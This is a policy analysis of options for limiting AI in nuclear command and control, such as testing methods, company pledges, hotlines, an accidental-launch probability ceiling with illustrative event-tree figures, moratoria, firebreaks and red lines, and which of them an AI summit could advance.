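Saltini's idea of "fear mapping" could give such a session a focus. Nuclear-armed states would list which of their rivals' uses of AI worry them most, and a UN body would compile the answers. Technical experts could then comment on how realistic each fear is. For example, they could explain how much tracking mobile missiles depends on better image recognition and how much on having enough satellites overhead.

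Anyone could check whether the host had published the summary and whether a disarmament body had discussed it. The most likely failure is that nobody would read the summary. Developers might also use the session to advertise, or say very little because they have military customers.

### Shared methods for testing

AI companies and government testing institutes could agree on how to test AI that supports high-stakes decisions. They would not need to mention nuclear weapons, since hospital staff and power grid operators also have to judge alarms quickly.

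The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI together under realistic conditions. Participants at its roundtable called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, so a high average score does not prove that a model is safe for a particular job.

A simple test could give volunteers a mixture of real and false alarms, with and without AI advice, and vary the time they have to respond. To show with 95% confidence that a team mistakes fewer than 1% of false alarms for real ones, the team would have to identify about 300 false alarms in a row correctly. The test is affordable, and other laboratories could repeat it.

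Armed forces could then use the same method in private. Saltini went further and wanted a central laboratory where the P5 would test their AI applications together. That seems unlikely, because each country would show its rivals where its software fails. Sharing only a method would reveal much less, but a government could treat a good result with volunteers as proof that its own officers would do equally well in a real crisis.

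### Pledges by AI companies

Developers could easily promise not to supply a model with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but a pledge about models used for warning and advice would matter more. The Federation of American Scientists worries about "function creep", in which a tool adopted for support work is gradually used for more sensitive decisions. It wants government agencies to require new reviews, tests and authorisation before that happens. Developers could write the same condition into their contracts.

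The wording would need care, because a promise to avoid all nuclear work would also rule out work on reducing the risk of nuclear war. According to Su and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have worked with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, partly on reducing that risk.

All the leading developers, including Chinese ones, would have to sign a pledge, or customers could switch suppliers as the Pentagon did. Journalists could read a published pledge but couldn't see how a customer used the model on a classified network. Kimball argues that the companies profiting from AI "cannot be counted on" and wants legislation and international agreements. That is a fair warning against relying on pledges alone, but a pledge could take effect long before a treaty.

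### A separate declaration by willing states

Governments that want more than a general sentence could sign a separate document, as some did on AI-enabled weapons at the Paris summit in 2025. Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, suggest several confidence-building measures that could go into it:

- *National declarations.* Each nuclear-armed state would publish its strategy for AI in nuclear forces and commit itself to safe use.
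- *Hotlines for AI incidents.* Two rivals would set up a direct line, or adapt an existing one, to clear up misunderstandings about AI-related operations. Su and colleagues think this could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.
- *Rules of behaviour.* Governments would agree on how AI-enabled systems should act near each other's forces. The models are a 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities.

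The rules of behaviour are the easiest of these to check, because a navy can often see what a rival's drone ship is doing. Checking would be harder under water, where an encounter with a missile submarine would be most dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute would add a promise not to attack nuclear command systems or crisis communications, or poison the data that a rival's AI learns from. American and Chinese experts have made related proposals for incidents in which AI interferes with a nuclear command network, as AsiaOne reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They want people to control any consequential cyberattack, and they want a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

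A declaration needs at least one nuclear-armed signatory to have much effect. Britain and France are the most plausible candidates, since both signed the REAIM document in February 2026. If neither joined, the declaration would have the same weakness as the TPNW parties' texts on AI.

### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan (2024) make the most detailed proposal for limiting AI inside NC3. They argue that a promise of human control specifies a method but not how safe the result must be. They propose that governments agree on a maximum probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and let each country decide how to stay below it.

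The idea comes from nuclear power. American regulators used to require particular safety features without calculating how likely an accident was. A government study in 1975 began to change this by tracing the chains of failures that could lead to a release of radiation and estimating the probability of each. By 1986 regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large release per million years of reactor operation. They explain the approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but can be opened by either a ripcord or an automatic device.

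Saltini and Pan suggest using an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. In their example, the fault is an AI system inventing threat data. The table uses made-up figures to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Independent safeguards | Backup shares the flaw | Shared flaw, during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI invents a threat, per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
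| Backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Leaders launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launch, per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 |

In the first case, the risk is a tenth of the ceiling. But a government would have to add up the risks from every possible starting fault, and twenty faults like this one would together exceed the ceiling. The government would then have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

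In the second case, developers trained the backup on the same data as the main system, so both tend to make the same mistakes. The risk is five times the ceiling, although the country has the same number of safeguards. In the third, which has a human in the loop like the other two, operators under pressure also miss more errors, and the risk is fifty times the ceiling.

The calculation can show an engineer which safeguard to improve, but it is much less useful as an international promise because nobody could confirm the result by observation. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000,000, a country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The nine nuclear-armed states have roughly 500 years of combined experience. Even with no accidental launches, and assuming a constant risk, that record shows only that the yearly chance for an average state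 is below about 1 in 170.

Governments would therefore have to trust the estimates in the event tree. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human error and organisational culture, which matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. A rival would also want to see how each country had reached its number, but a complete event tree would show it how to sabotage the system.

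Governments might also disagree about whether the ceiling is low enough. If all nine states were exactly at the ceiling, the chance of at least one accidental launch over a century would be about 1 in 11,000. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find even the lowest achievable risk too high, or may be unable to calculate it. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

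### A moratorium based on risk scores

In 2023 Saltini proposed a simpler limit. The P5 would stop adding high-risk AI models to the most sensitive parts of NC3 until the models were fully interpretable (people could understand how they reached their answers) and the other technical risks had been solved.

Saltini would decide which models are high-risk by scoring both the technology and its use. The technical score covers transparency, reliability, performance, the range of tasks a model can do and how well it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers how prone the model is to false outputs, how vulnerable it is to hackers and whether people can control what it does. A more capable model can score as riskier because it may bring new dangers.

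The score for use depends on how much autonomy the system has (light, partial or full) and on the job it does:

| Impact of a fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication routes, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Retaliating autonomously |

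Under this scheme, a language model that suggests options to a president would be a clear candidate for the pause, while a simple program that checks batteries would not. Other cases are harder to classify because one program might both analyse sensor data, which counts as moderate, and spot launch preparations, which counts as high. Saltini called the scheme an initial framework and did not set weights or a cut-off score, so governments would have to negotiate them.

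A moratorium would be easiest to accept now, while there is little public evidence of deep learning in NC3. But no outsider could check compliance, and the pause might become permanent because nobody knows when models will be fully interpretable. By 2024 Saltini had become more critical of this kind of rule. Saltini and Pan argued that excluding certain types of frontier AI might create a false sense of security, because it doesn't guarantee that the risk of an accident falls below any particular level.

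### Firebreaks

Kimball wants automatic firebreaks, which are barriers that stop a fault in one part of a system from spreading to another. They would block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approved it. For example, engineers would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can order a launch. Kimball would also ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans.

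A physical gap would be easier to inspect than the workings of a neural network, though an inspector would have to enter a command centre. It would also prevent a faulty program from sending a launch order itself, but it would not stop a false warning from misleading a president. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants a second source of information wherever governments use AI to detect threats.

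Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism as another fail-safe, drawing on the safety pledges that companies made at the Seoul AI summit. A shutdown mechanism is riskier in a warning centre than in a chatbot, because an enemy who found the switch could use it to stop the country from detecting an attack. More generally, any safeguard that can block a mistaken order might also block a genuine one.

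A summit has no finished list of firebreaks to adopt. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley to write one. The partners plan to test their proposals in the American context, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts whether the proposals would suit other countries. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that governments need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

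Until such a list exists, governments could at least report on what they already do. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts, and the Arms Control Association wants independent audits as well. The nuclear-armed states would accept reports more readily than audits, but they could also leave things out of reports much more easily.

### Red lines and autonomous nuclear weapons

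In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They included ten Nobel laureates and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceDaily explains that a red line would be an internationally agreed ban on a use of AI considered too risky in any circumstances, such as giving AI command of nuclear arsenals.

The signatories wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that this would be difficult, and by early December governments had not agreed on a set of red lines. The nuclear example may be the easiest red line to accept, but it would change little by itself, like other promises about the launch decision.

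Su and colleagues propose a narrower ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover any autonomous vehicle that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise describe a nuclear-capable drone as conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet, but Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which it would have to give up. Other countries could sometimes observe the vehicles, but they would struggle to tell how much of the steering and targeting was autonomous.

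### Which measures need a summit

| Measure | Whose agreement matters most | Does it need an AI summit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence on human control | Nuclear-armed states | No, but a summit could bring in India |
| Chapter in the scientific report | The report's experts | Yes, in practice |
| Technical session | The host and speakers from AI companies | Yes, to bring developers and diplomats together |
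| Shared testing methods | Testing institutes and developers | No, though a summit could start the work |
| Company pledges | Competing developers | Largely, so that they sign together |
| Separate declaration | At least one nuclear-armed state | No |
| Limits on AI in NC3 | Each state that accepts them | No |

The most demanding proposals were meant for forums other than AI summits. Saltini and Pan wanted the United States and China to agree on safety goals first and then involve others through the P5, the NPT and REAIM. Su and colleagues also preferred existing security forums and thought a new one for AI and nuclear weapons was unrealistic.

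An AI summit is most useful for work that depends on developers or on scientists whom governments have already commissioned. Some of that work would have to begin well before the summit. The 2026 scientific report came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. If the next edition is also timed to a summit, its writers would need a request for a nuclear chapter early in 2027.
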